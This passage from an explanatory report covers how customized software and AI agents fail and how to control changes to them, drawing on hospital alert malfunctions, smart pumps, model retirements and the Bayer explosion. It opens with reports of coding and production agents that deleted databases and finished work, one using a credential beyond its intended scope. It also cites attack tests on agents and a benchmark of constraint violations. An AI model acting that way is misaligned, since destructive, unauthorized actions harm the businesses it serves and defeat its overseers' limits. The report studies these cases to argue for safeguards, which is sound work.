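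The next morning, rental businesses had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) classifies the event as having caused direct harm, including a 30-hour outage. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company later recovered all the data.

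When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. The list is poor evidence of what caused the deletion, since a language model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate. But it does show that written safeguards can be worded too narrowly. One rule the agent quoted prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" without an explicit request. Git manages versions of code, so the wording did not cover deleting a database, though anyone reading the rule would expect it to.

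PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it gave access to the whole Railway account. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit a token. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious. In Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the security executive Ram Varadarajan asks why anyone would give an agent such credentials without a circuit breaker. PocketOS had not meant to give its agent the token, but in practice an agent's permissions include every working credential in any file it can read.

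Railway's design made the damage from the mistake worse. A customer who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same command deleted it immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. The delay works regardless of which model a customer uses or what instructions the model has.

A second case is less well documented. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that in 2026 an agent with access to a production server deleted a finished season of the Swedish version of *The Challenge*. The backup had failed, so editors had to start again from the raw footage. Unnamed sources described the agent's role, while the broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" instead of AI. Both explanations could be true, since someone had to give the agent access to the server.

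Neither case involved patients. Hospital cases may take longer to become known because ECRI, a US patient safety organization, opened its reporting network to AI errors only in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*).

### Permissions enforced outside the model

Pirch and colleagues argue that an agent's runtime should restrict the model the way an operating system stops a user from opening a protected file, no matter how good the reasons for access sound. Each skill would declare the access it needs, and the runtime would check every tool request against that declaration. A weather skill, for instance, would have no access to private email. The runtime would also keep a log that the agent can add to but not erase, so people could reconstruct what happened.

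The researchers tested how close current products come to this, using 16 attacks on four agents. The attacker either sent the agent messages or got it to install a malicious skill. OpenClaw, with default settings, was vulnerable to all 16. IronClaw, which its developers designed for security, was vulnerable to seven, and another four did not apply to it. None of the four agents could stop one user from getting another user's data or stop unauthorized messages to outsiders.

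Settings made a large difference. The researchers turned on Nanobot's sandbox, which confines the program to certain files and resources and is off by default. Nanobot, a deliberately small agent, resisted all five attacks meant to break out of the sandbox. OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, failed all five. Pirch and colleagues want secure settings to be the default because they don't think ordinary users can be expected to know which settings matter.

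A stronger model stopped some attacks but not all of them. When the researchers ran OpenClaw on GPT-5.5, five of the 16 attacks still worked without being adapted to the new model. On IronClaw, six of the original seven still worked. These tests involved deliberate attacks, so they do not measure how often an agent harms a site by accident. But a runtime that blocks an attacker's command to overwrite a file will also block the same command when the agent issues it by mistake.

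The hospital in the invented example could let its agent read orders, draft new ones and message the on-call pharmacist, but not sign, change or cancel anything. If the agent then took "clear the backlog" to mean "cancel everything", the runtime would reject each cancellation, even with nobody watching. The hospital would also have to make sure that the agent could not find a doctor's login in another file. Pharmacists and doctors would have more work, because they would have to approve each draft. They would still need to read the drafts carefully, since these permissions would not stop the agent from drafting an order with the wrong dose.

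## How local changes decay and how updates break them

A local change can stop working even if nobody at the site edits it again. It relies on drug codes, record fields and vendor software, and the people who alter those may not know the change exists. The change therefore carries maintenance debt, meaning that someone will have to check it, and sometimes repair it, whenever something it relies on changes.

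Programmers have long used the term "technical debt" for the extra work a quick solution causes later. In a 2015 paper, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley and colleagues at Google applied the idea to systems that learn from data. Programming tools can usually show which parts of a program depend on each other, but few tools show which models depend on a particular data field. Because a trained model combines its inputs, changing one can affect any of its results.

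Hospital alerts follow written rules, so investigators can trace exactly how one failed.

### Four broken alerts at one hospital

Amiodarone treats irregular heartbeats but can disturb the thyroid gland. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had an alert that suggested a thyroid test for patients who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. The alert recognized amiodarone by an internal code, 40. In November 2009 the code changed to 7099, and nobody updated the alert.

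At first the alert seemed to work normally, because patients already taking amiodarone kept the old code in their records and new patients would not have triggered the alert for a year anyway. The number of alerts then slowly fell as new patients replaced old ones. In February 2013 a researcher was demonstrating the system for another study when the alert failed to appear for several test patients. Staff fixed the rule the next day.

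The discovery led Wright, Hickman and colleagues to plot the daily counts of all 201 active alerts (*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, 2016). One graph showed that a reminder to give two-year-olds the lead test that Massachusetts law requires had stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011. Someone had added conditions on sex and smoking status to the rule, probably by mistake, without specifying which values should match, so the rule could never be true. The staff's change log had no entry for this rule since 2006, and the automatic log was faulty, so the investigators had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened.

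The third malfunction began with a software upgrade that included a small cleanup of the code for reminders. The cleanup was not supposed to change how reminders worked, but it triggered many reminders for the wrong patients. The record of a healthy two-month-old boy, for example, showed reminders for a mammogram and a Pap smear.

The fourth affected a reminder to prescribe aspirin or a similar drug for patients with coronary artery disease. The rule relied on a separate service to list the drugs in that class. After a server restart, a database fault made the service return an empty list, so the reminder appeared even for patients already taking aspirin.

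| Alert | How long the fault lasted | Estimated effect | How people found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test | Over three years | 9,774 missing alerts | By chance, in a demonstration |
| Lead test | 850 days | 176,708 missing alerts | In a graph of past alert counts |
| All reminders | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts | Users complained at once |
| Aspirin and similar drugs | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts | Users complained almost at once |

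The faults that silenced an alert lasted for years, while those that produced extra alerts lasted days or weeks. Doctors notice an absurd reminder but have no reason to notice that one is missing. The table counts alerts rather than patients, and the same alert can appear several times for one patient. The study did not measure harm.

Brigham had written this record system itself, so its investigators could read the source code and interview the developers. They still struggled to reconstruct what had changed. A hospital with a commercial system would probably need the vendor's help.

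### How common such failures are

Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee hospitals' clinical software, through a professional mailing list. Of the 29 who replied, 27 (93%) had experienced at least one malfunction, and 11 had four or more a year. Eighteen (62%) named an upgrade of the electronic health record as a cause, and the same number named changes to codes or data fields. Users had reported malfunctions at 24 of the sites, but ongoing testing had found them at only nine.

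The sample is small, and people who had experienced problems may have been more likely to reply, so the 93% is not a reliable estimate for all hospitals. It does suggest the failures were not unique to Brigham's homemade software, because 49 of 50 recent contributors to the mailing list worked at organizations with commercial systems.

A later paper with more cases, *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018), classifies 68 malfunctions from 14 US sites by cause, how people discovered them, when they began and how they affected the alert. The most frequent causes were errors in building a rule, errors in deciding what the rule should do, and new terms or concepts introduced later. Only the last is clearly decay. A rule with a design error can be wrong from its first day, so a site that tests its rules only after updates may never find the error.

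### Nine years of custom tools at a children's hospital

The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia customized its Epic record system more deeply than most hospitals. Its staff wrote the Care Assistant, a set of web-based tools that run inside the record and can read and change patient data. *Assessing the Safety of Custom Web-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2019) reviews the tools' failures from 2008 to 2016, when they supplied 20 kinds of decision support. The hospital's team found five malfunctions.

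Two of them seriously disrupted clinical work. In one, an update slowed down the tool that advises on vaccinations. When doctors closed a patient's record before the tool had finished, the whole record system froze, and the outage lasted two hours. In the other, staff accidentally released a planned server move too early. The record system then tried to reach the tools on servers that were not ready, and nearly all the tools were unavailable for three hours. The team had been tracking its settings in a single spreadsheet that two departments shared.

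The other three faults had smaller effects. A faulty button in one tool disabled keyboard shortcuts for a few clinicians for a day. Later, the hospital introduced a feature that let doctors sign off visits from their inbox. It opened and closed records so quickly that the Care Assistant tried to save data before it had finished loading, which crashed the record system. The hospital withdrew the feature for 52 days while the team rewrote its software, so the local tools delayed an improvement to the main system. The fifth fault never reached the live system. While preparing for an Epic upgrade, the programmers accidentally disabled the function that locks a workstation, and a tester noticed 34 days later.

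Five hours of serious disruption in nine years is a good record, and data-center failures unrelated to customization caused worse disruptions at the hospital. But the count probably leaves out silent failures, because the team relied heavily on reports of major incidents. The hospital recorded these only after at least five users had complained, and a missing thyroid reminder would rarely lead to five complaints. Several of the reviewers had helped build the tools. Even so, four of the five malfunctions affected parts of the record outside the Care Assistant, so testing only the custom tools would not have been enough.

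The team has since replaced the spreadsheet with an application that requires a comment on every change and keeps a full history.

### The risk of staying on an old version

A site can avoid some of this breakage by postponing updates, but it then keeps the old version's faults. More than 100 organizations were still using version 1 of the Epic sepsis model about three years after the more accurate version 2 came out. The four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied used version 1 for live alerts until they switched, between August 2023 and November 2024. The last to switch was the University of Michigan, whose researchers had published version 1's poor results in 2021. Local training may be one reason for such delays, since a hospital has to prepare its records and test the tuned model before switching.

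A site's own updates can also arrive late, as happens with hospital infusion pumps. These pumps deliver drugs into a vein, and "smart" pumps check each programmed dose against a drug library, a list of limits that the hospital can revise and send out wirelessly. *Prevalence of wireless smart-pump drug library update delays* (DeLaurentis, Hsu and Bitan, 2018) studied 49 US hospitals in 12 health systems. For each new library, it counted the days until the last alert from any pump still using the old one. Eleven of the 12 systems had delays, with medians ranging from 22 to 192 days, and the longest delay was 661 days.

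These figures describe the slowest pumps, and most may have updated much sooner. But until a slow pump updates, it checks doses against the old limits, which may let a dangerous dose through or raise a false alarm about a correct one. *Unintended Patient Safety Risks Due to Wireless Smart Infusion Pump Library Update*, by Hsu, Delaurentis and colleagues, examined both kinds of error at three hospitals in one health system. The health system released 25 library versions in two years, about one every 29 days, and half of its pumps took at least six days to receive a new version.

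Staff may not realize that a pump is out of date. Delaurentis, Walroth and colleagues (2019) surveyed five health systems in Indianapolis for *Stakeholder perceptions of smart infusion pumps and drug library updates* and found that only 18% of respondents knew that a running pump might not have the latest library. They attribute such gaps partly to a two-step update process and to pumps that make the current version hard to find.

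A hospital can shorten these delays. According to *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration*, staff at Parkview Health test each library on a training system, release it, and search storage units and ambulances for missing pumps. They typically update 75% of the pumps within 72 hours.

### When a vendor retires the model

Developers who use a hosted AI model can pin a version, meaning their software always requests the same dated release. Pinning protects an agent from many unexpected changes until the vendor shuts that release down, after which every request fails.

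*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) studied how developers cope with model shutdowns by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using changes to public code on GitHub. An estimated 82% of the changes that moved an application off a retired model came after the shutdown date, and the median change came 39 days after it. Some of these applications may not have been in use at the time. Two reviewers checked a sample and classed 40% of the late changes as repairs to live systems and 45% as planned changes that mentioned no failure. Public code also includes many hobby projects, but popular projects were just as late as obscure ones.

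Longer notice seemed to help. Developers were late in 89% of moves away from Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, but in only 13% of moves away from OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year's notice. Leaving the Assistants API also meant rewriting code rather than replacing a model's name, which may have encouraged developers to plan ahead. The benefit of six months' notice is much less clear, because developers were still late in 59% to 97% of moves for four OpenAI retirements with about that much notice.

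In about 8% of the confirmed cases, the application failed silently. Its code caught the error and carried on, for example by returning an empty result. One application that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A hospital agent with the same flaw might report that it had found no drug interactions when it had not checked for any.

More deeply customized applications took more work to move to a new model. The median change added six lines of code for applications that used only prompts, 63 for agents with tools and 693 for applications with a fine-tuned model. Fine-tuned applications needed the most new code because a tuned version does not carry over to a new base model, though their figure is less certain because it comes from only 62 applications. Developers who had been through an earlier retirement were no more likely to act before the next one.

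### The same prompt on a new model

A replacement model may accept the old instructions but follow them differently. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) measured this for upgrades from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Xu and Wu asked each model the same 900 test questions 50 times, with the same prompts and settings. They counted a question as reliably worse if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was statistically significant.

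On each of the three tests, every upgrade made performance reliably better on some questions and reliably worse on others. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, for example, the average score for following instructions rose by 1.9 points, but performance became reliably worse on 8.3% of the questions. Across all the comparisons in which the average improved, performance became reliably worse on 4.4% to 8.3% of the questions. Xu and Wu chose tests that were difficult for these models, so an agent that does routine work might lose less.

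Some losses were only in format. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points under strict marking but hardly at all under marking that allowed small differences in format. A person could read the new answers just as easily, but software that expects an exact format might reject them. An agent that passes its output to a hospital's ordering system could therefore fail even though the content is correct.

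Missing instructions cause some of the changes. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) examined updates to GPT-4o and Llama models and found that performance worsened in 22.9% of cases. Large losses were almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt left unstated. After one minor update, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce skimmable text, which it had previously done without instructions. A hospital should therefore write down the behavior it depends on, but limit the number of requirements in each prompt, because accuracy on stated requirements fell as prompts included more of them.

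Updates can also make a model less safe. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 agent scenarios. The rate of misconduct rose by 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 points for GPT. Changes in Claude Opus and several other families were small enough to be due to chance. Forty scenarios are too few to predict how an update would affect a particular site, but the result shows that a deployer can lose some protection by accepting a vendor's newer model.

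Returning to the old version is not always safe either. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), a study of models that judge search results, found that reversing a successful upgrade could lose more correct judgments than the upgrade had lost. One of the two prompts led to many more losses than the other in nearly every model family.

### Outdated instructions and altered tools

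An agent's instructions can become wrong even if the model stays the same. The best measurements come from software projects, where developers keep instruction files for coding agents. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a check of 356 public projects, which found that 23% had instruction files referring to code that no longer existed. It also describes a test in which agents followed an outdated file's instruction to store amounts of money in a format that can cause rounding errors, even though the project's existing code used whole cents.

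Routine editing does not reliably remove such lines. In the projects that *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) examined, people kept editing the files without correcting those lines. One file still gave the old location of the folder where agents were to put new code, although a second file in the same project already gave the new one. A hospital could have the same problem if it changed its transfer procedure in one set of agent instructions but not another.

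Changes to tools can be harder to notice because the agent's request may still be valid. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5.6 Sol prepared a request with the recipient left blank. The tool's description said that a blank meant a safe default. While the request waited for permission, the researchers updated the tool so that a blank meant a protected recipient. All 12 delayed requests in this part of the experiment went to the protected recipient. The failure is similar to that of the amiodarone rule, except that the agent took a wrong action instead of staying silent. Naming the recipient in the request would have avoided relying on a default that someone else could change.

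A deployer's own change procedures may miss all this. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that a vendor's model release is not a change event inside the organization that uses the model, so nothing there triggers a review. The paper proposes suspending the agent until it passes a new validation. This rule is strict, and a hospital would need another way to do the agent's work in the meantime.

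### Detecting silent failures

Regression testing means rerunning the same test cases after each change to find results that have become worse. Wright and colleagues recommend it for clinical alerts after any related change and after major upgrades, and say it should cover existing rules as well as new ones. They want someone other than the person who built a rule to test it.

*RADE* (2026) gives a simple measure for AI systems. Testers record what the old and new versions do with each request x, such as answer, refuse, pass the case to a person or approve an action. The drift is the probability that the two outcomes differ:

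D = P(outcome of old version for x ≠ outcome of new version for x)

If 12 of 200 test requests have different outcomes, D is 6%, and staff know which 12 to inspect. Some of the differences may be improvements. D does not count changes within the same type of outcome, such as a correct dose that becomes a wrong one, so staff still have to check the content of the answers.

Running each test case once is not enough to tell whether an update has made an agent worse. In Xu and Wu's comparisons, 202 results were reliably worse after an upgrade, but a single run of each model showed no change for 105 of them. About half of the apparent losses in single runs were on questions where performance had not reliably declined. If an update reduces an agent's success on a case from 100% to 80%, the agent will still pass a single test four times out of five, but it will pass ten in a row only about 11% of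 the time. A hospital could reserve repeated runs for its most dangerous cases.

Test cases can also go out of date. A saved test patient with the old amiodarone code would still have triggered the thyroid alert after the code changed, so the test would have passed for the whole three years. Staff would have had to enter the drug again through the live ordering system to catch the fault. The Philadelphia team suggests recording real sequences of work and replaying them in a copy of the system, which would also test the timing that caused its sign-off failure. The hospital would have to keep making new recordings for this method to catch a changed code.

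Preparing such tests takes work but can make later updates faster. According to *Prompt Migration* (2025), the software company Tursio needed a couple of months the first time it adapted its prompts to a new model. With a fixed set of tests and a guide to the new model, it needed a couple of weeks.

Tests cover only the cases that someone thought to include, so sites also need to watch what the system does in daily use. The Brigham investigators estimated how many alerts were missing by fitting a simple model to the normal periods, allowing for long-term growth and quieter weekends, and comparing its predictions with the actual counts. The Philadelphia team now gets automatic warnings about unusual spikes or lulls in use. A deployer could do the same for an AI agent by counting its refusals, orders and the cases it passes to staff. A sudden fall in cases passed to staff might mean that the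 work has become easier, or that the agent no longer passes on cases that need their help.

Counts work best for abrupt changes such as the loss of the lead reminder. The amiodarone alert declined so gradually that a comparison with the previous week would have shown almost nothing. A better check would have been to compare the number of alerts with the number of patients who, according to pharmacy records, had taken the drug for a year.

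## How industrial plants control changes to site-specific software

Every chemical plant has its own tanks, pipes and reactions, so no vendor can sell one finished control program that suits them all. Plants normally customize their software locally, and a mistake in doing so can kill people, so engineers have developed strict rules for who may write, change or switch off a plant's software.

### Certified controllers and local programs

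A programmable logic controller is a rugged computer that reads sensors and operates valves, pumps and motors. Its vendor designs the hardware and the built-in software. For safety work, plants usually buy an independently certified controller. The plant's engineers or a contractor then write the application program, which contains rules such as "close the inlet valve when the tank is 90% full". Large plants link many controllers into a distributed control system, which operators run from screens in a control room.

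A controller's safety certificate doesn't cover the program that a plant's engineers write for it. If an engineer enters a tank's shutoff level as 99% instead of 90%, the certified controller will let the tank overfill. Similarly, a vendor's checks on its AI model don't cover the instructions that a deployer writes for it.

Plants limit the damage from such errors by using two systems. The ordinary control system keeps temperatures, levels and flows in their normal range, and engineers adjust it often. The safety instrumented system has its own controller and usually its own sensors and valves. It acts only when a measurement crosses a dangerous limit, typically by shutting the process down. Plants keep the two systems separate because an error in the ordinary program may cause the danger, and a safeguard inside the same program could fail at the same time.

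The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), counts everything a safety function needs as part of the safety system, including utilities such as electricity (*Control systems*). HSE tells its inspectors of major chemical sites to look closely at any plant whose only protection is a safety instrumented system (*Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports*). Most plants also have mechanical safeguards, such as relief valves that open under pressure.

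### What IEC 61511 requires

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, requires a plant to write down what each safety function must do before anyone programs it. The specification might state the temperature at which a valve must close and how quickly. Programmers work from this specification, and testers check the finished program against it.

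The standard covers programs in restricted languages, such as ladder logic, which looks like a wiring diagram. These languages make it easier for a reviewer to see everything a program can do. A plant that uses a general-purpose programming language has to meet a more demanding standard, IEC 61508.

A bypass temporarily turns off a safety function, perhaps so that a technician can replace a sensor. Under IEC 61511, a plant may keep running with a bypass only if it has analyzed the hazard and put other adequate protection in place. The US edition also requires key locks or passwords on bypass switches. Anyone who wants to modify the program must first work out which safety functions the change could affect and get authorization, then retest those functions after the change.

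### What went wrong in 34 incidents

In *Out of control* (2003), the regulator HSE classified control system failures by the stage at which the main cause arose. The booklet describes 12 incidents in detail and summarizes 22 more, according to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004). They include a fatal crushing, an acid spill and a drilling rig that tilted. HSE published percentages, which correspond to the following numbers of incidents.

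| Stage at which the main cause arose | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 15 | 44.1% |
| Design and implementation | 5 | 14.7% |
| Installation and commissioning | 2 | 5.9% |
| Operation and maintenance | 5 | 14.7% |
| Changes after commissioning | 7 | 20.6% |

Twenty of the 34 failures were therefore built in before anyone installed the equipment. A plant that reviewed only later changes would have missed them. The same problem arises when a site asks an AI agent for the wrong thing, even if the agent does exactly what it was told.

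The percentages are rough. HSE picked the 34 incidents to show that people could have prevented obvious defects, so they are not a random sample. Even if they were, the true share due to later changes could be anywhere from about 10% to 37%. The booklet also does not count the changes that went well, so it cannot show whether changing a working system is riskier than leaving it alone. The analysis dates from 1995, and HSE did not redo it for the 2003 edition, though it considers the lessons still valid.

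Some changes go unreviewed because nobody thinks of them as software changes. Hodgins (2024), in *Design and implementation of safety systems*, describes a technician who smooths a sensor's jumpy reading at an operator's request. The smoothing also delays the reading, so the safety system may react too late in an emergency. Hodgins, who trains customers for the instrument maker Endress+Hauser, writes that plants usually review changes to the controller's logic carefully but often don't review changes to sensor settings. This is an expert's observation, not a measurement, and Hodgins recommends a type of software that instrument makers sell, but the technical point is sound. A hospital could make the same mistake by reviewing its agent's instructions but not the settings of the tools that supply its data.

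### The explosion at Bayer CropScience

On August 28, 2008, a vessel exploded at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, and killed two workers. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents, reconstructed the events in *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011).

The vessel, called the residue treater, destroyed the toxic insecticide methomyl left in waste solvent. Methomyl gives off heat as it breaks down. Operators were supposed to partly fill the treater with clean solvent, heat the solvent to 135 °C, and only then add the waste. At that temperature the methomyl broke down as it arrived, and the solvent absorbed the heat. If waste entered a cold vessel, the methomyl would accumulate and could later react all at once.

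An interlock is a control that prevents an action until certain conditions are met. One interlock kept the waste valve shut when the treater was too cold, another when liquid was not circulating through the vessel, and a third when the pressure was too high.

Several operators told the CSB that the heater could reach only about 130 °C, which was too low to satisfy the temperature interlock. During earlier start-ups, some of them had bypassed the interlock and opened the valve by hand when the solvent was 5 to 10 degrees too cold. The heat from the methomyl then raised the temperature the rest of the way, and because this worked, it became a habit.

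That summer Bayer replaced the unit's Honeywell control system with one from Siemens. Operators already used the Siemens system on a neighboring unit, and managers assumed they needed little further training. But the methomyl process was harder to run, and some measurements now appeared in different units of measurement. Operators taped conversion sheets to the console, but not all the sheets were ready. One operator said that at first "we were pretty much guessing" about solvent amounts.

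The restart began before the work was finished. One solvent line was missing a valve, and a cooling-water valve was broken. Both faults left too much of one solvent in the mixture, so the methomyl stayed dissolved when it should have formed crystals. Workers opened a centrifuge, found no crystals, and concluded that the unit was not making methomyl. But laboratory samples contained up to 4% methomyl, eight times the limit, and the staff did not review the results. The waste bound for the treater contained as much as 40% methomyl, compared with about 22% normally.

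At about 4 a.m. on August 28, an operator opened the valve and began feeding this waste into the nearly empty, unheated treater. Operators had bypassed the temperature interlock, and the programmers had left the circulation interlock bypassed. The night shift did not tell the day shift that the treater was filling, so nobody took the scheduled sample.

An operator started the circulation pump at 6:14 p.m., when the liquid was between 60 and 65 °C. The temperature soon began to rise. The steam valve for the heater was closed and all the heat was coming from the reaction, but this looked like a normal start-up. A high-pressure alarm sounded at about 10:25 p.m. The control room operator suspected a blocked vent, a common fault, and sent two colleagues to check. The treater exploded at 10:33 p.m., as they approached it. One died at the scene and the other 41 days later. Officials told more than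 40,000 residents to stay indoors for over three hours.

A tank of methyl isocyanate, the chemical that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, stood about 70 feet from the treater. A steel blast shield protected the tank.

### Who could have noticed

The CSB found many contributing faults, but in its news release it named the deliberate override of the interlocks as a principal cause. The interlocks would have kept the valve shut at 60 °C even though the staff had misread the chemistry, skipped the samples and left the steam valve closed.

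Supervisors commonly stayed logged in so that operators could switch off troublesome safeguards during start-up without entering the passwords meant to control these bypasses. Similarly, the PocketOS coding agent could delete a database because someone had left a credential accessible to it.

People at the site had several earlier chances to correct this. After a fatal explosion in the unit in 1993, under an earlier owner, investigators recommended better procedures for bypassing interlocks. In 2005, a team analyzing the unit's hazards wrote that it had no safety instrumented system and that operators could change programs and alarm settings without authorization. The team did not recommend tighter access, and the weakness carried over to the new system. The team also judged the treater safe, assuming that its interlocks would always be on. Managers did not know that operators were bypassing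 them.

The case is a poor argument against local customization in general, because no vendor could have supplied a standard program for this unit and the local temperature rule was a good one. But the rule required 135 °C and the heater stopped at 130 °C, so operators removed the safeguard. Engineers could instead have repaired the heater or studied whether a lower limit was safe.

### Management of change, step by step

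Management of change is meant to force that kind of study. US law has required it at plants with highly hazardous chemicals since the 1990s. Companies divide the process differently, but it usually includes the six steps below. The last column lists what each step could have caught at Bayer.

| Step | What people do | What it could have caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe | Write down the change and the reason for it, even if it is temporary | The habit of bypassing the temperature interlock, and the weak heater behind it |
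| 2. Analyze | Ask what could go wrong during normal running, start-up and shutdown | Concentrated waste entering a cold vessel while the interlock is off |
| 3. Approve | Have an authorized person accept the change and set an end date | Bypasses that operators made through a supervisor's open login |
| 4. Prepare | Update the procedures and train the staff | Unfamiliar units, missing conversion sheets and a procedure still in draft |
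| 5. Test | Check the installed equipment and software before start-up | The missing, broken and closed valves, and the interlock that programmers left off |
| 6. Close | Finish open tasks, remove temporary settings and record the result | Unfinished checks that had no due date |

The fifth step would probably have caught the most problems. Bayer's procedure called for a trial run with solvent alone, which the staff carried out on other equipment but not on the treater. The trial would have filled the vessel with clean solvent and shown that the heater was getting no steam. It might also have revealed a programming error that closed both the heating and the cooling valves when the system switched between them. The CSB concluded that this error did not cause the explosion, because by then even full cooling could not have stopped the reaction.

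Bayer used its management of change program that same summer to replace the corroded treater with a stainless steel one. The CSB found that the new vessel played no part in the accident. Bayer also reviewed the control system before start-up, but the reviewers marked some unfinished items as complete. They confirmed on the treater's checklist that operating procedures adequately covered the change, although nobody had updated the procedures for the new control system.

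Reviews also have to cover how people actually work. The written procedure was more than 1,000 pages long, and many operators told the CSB that they did not rely on it. Reviewers might have discovered the bypasses by asking operators how they started the treater, but would not have found them by comparing the software with the written procedure.

Bayer never rebuilt the methomyl unit. It later hired outside specialists to review the site's control rooms, and the CSB accepted the work as complete in April 2013 (CSB, *Recommendations Status Change Summary*).

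### How often to test a safeguard

A safety function may not be needed for years. If its valve seizes in the meantime, the plant runs normally and nobody notices, as when the hospital alerts stopped. Engineers therefore test these functions on a schedule and use a simple formula to help choose the interval.

Suppose a function fails at a constant rate of λ times a year, and a test every T years finds any failure. At time t after a test, the probability that the function has already failed is about λt. Averaging this from 0 to T gives the average probability of failure on demand (PFD), which is the chance that the function does not work when the plant needs it:

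PFD ≈ (1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

A failure is equally likely to occur at any point between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval, or T/2.

If the function fails 0.02 times a year, or once every 50 years, the chance that it won't work when needed is 0.02 × 1/2 = 1% with yearly tests and 0.02 × 5/2 = 5% with tests every five years. If a dangerous condition arises once every ten years, the function will fail to stop it about once in 1,000 years with yearly tests and once in 200 years with tests every five years.

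The approximation works when λT is small. (The exact figure for five-yearly testing is 4.8%.) It also assumes that staff repair faults immediately and that the test finds every fault, which is often too optimistic. If a yearly test finds only 80% of failures and the rest stay hidden until the plant replaces the device after 20 years, the PFD is 0.016 × 1/2 + 0.004 × 20/2 = 4.8%, so the yearly test gives no more protection than a complete test every five years.

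Bypassing a safety function adds to the risk. A function that is off for 88 hours a year is unavailable 1% of the time, which roughly doubles a 1% probability of failure on demand. This figure understates the risk if the bypass coincides with the hazard. At Bayer, operators switched off the temperature interlock during start-up, when the treater was most likely to be cold, so the interlock's probability of failure was 100% at that point, however reliable its hardware.

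The formula describes parts that wear out or break at random. Software does not wear out, so a constant λ has little meaning for a programming mistake, a bad specification or an AI model that misreads an instruction. Such faults appear after a change or when the software receives an unusual input. The reasoning about hidden failures still applies, so a deployer can test an agent's safeguards on a schedule as well as after each change.

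### Current guidance on AI in plants

Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance covers both conventional machine learning and AI agents built on language models.

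The guidance says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, mainly because they may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. The agencies expect plants to use language models mostly in business offices, on data copied out of the control network. Closer to the machinery, plants typically use smaller predictive models, for example to spot early signs of a failing pump.

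The agencies recommend that a plant send data out to the AI system without giving it a permanent connection back into the plant. In one of their examples, a model with read-only access recommends when to take equipment out of service for maintenance. A wrong recommendation could waste money or miss a coming failure, but the model cannot operate the equipment. Staff can put its recommendations through the plant's existing management of change process.

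For AI that controls equipment, the guidance asks for human involvement, safe operating limits and a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. It also suggests deciding in advance how poor the AI's performance must become before the plant switches. Operators should be able to turn off AI features that a vendor has built into its products, and vendors should tell customers when they discover that an AI feature can give improper advice. Plants should keep logs that distinguish the AI's actions from those of people and other machines.

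Human involvement has limits, as the agencies partly acknowledge when they warn that problems can escalate before operators notice. At Bayer, about eight minutes passed between the pressure alarm and the explosion. An experienced person was watching but misunderstood the alarm and sent two people toward the vessel. A person approving an AI's actions could make the same kind of mistake, so human approval should not replace an automatic interlock.

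The guidance also warns that staff who rely on AI can lose the skills they need to run the plant without it. Staff would have to practice manual operation regularly for manual control to work as a fallback.

The agencies leave it to the plant whether to buy an AI system, build one or have a vendor customize an existing one. Their advice is voluntary and rests on expert judgment, not on measured accident rates. They point out that technical standards for AI are mostly written for office systems and that AI may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires.

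### Controller code written by AI

If a language model writes a controller program instead of running the plant itself, engineers can read the program, test it on a simulated process and lock the approved version. The controller then follows fixed rules, and the model is no longer involved. IEC 61511's requirements for specification, testing and modification can apply to such a program as they do to one written by a person.

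But the tests have to be independent. If the same model writes both the program and the tests, both may contain the same misreading of the specification. A program that passes every test can still be dangerous if the specification itself is wrong, which was the most common main cause in HSE's incidents. At Bayer, for example, an engineer who asked for an interlock at 135 °C would have received one, but the heater would still have been too weak.

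Programs also need testing on real equipment. CISA and its partners suggest testing first in simple simulations, then on realistic test systems with actual hardware, and only later in the live plant. A simulation of the treater might have assumed that every valve was present and working.

An AI system that rewrites control logic while the plant is running is much harder to control this way, because the program in use may no longer be the one engineers approved. The guidance suggests safety limits, independent sensor readings and points at which a person must step in for such systems. Under a strict reading of management of change, each rewrite would need its own review, and the system would lose most of the speed that makes it attractive.

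### What an AI agent can borrow

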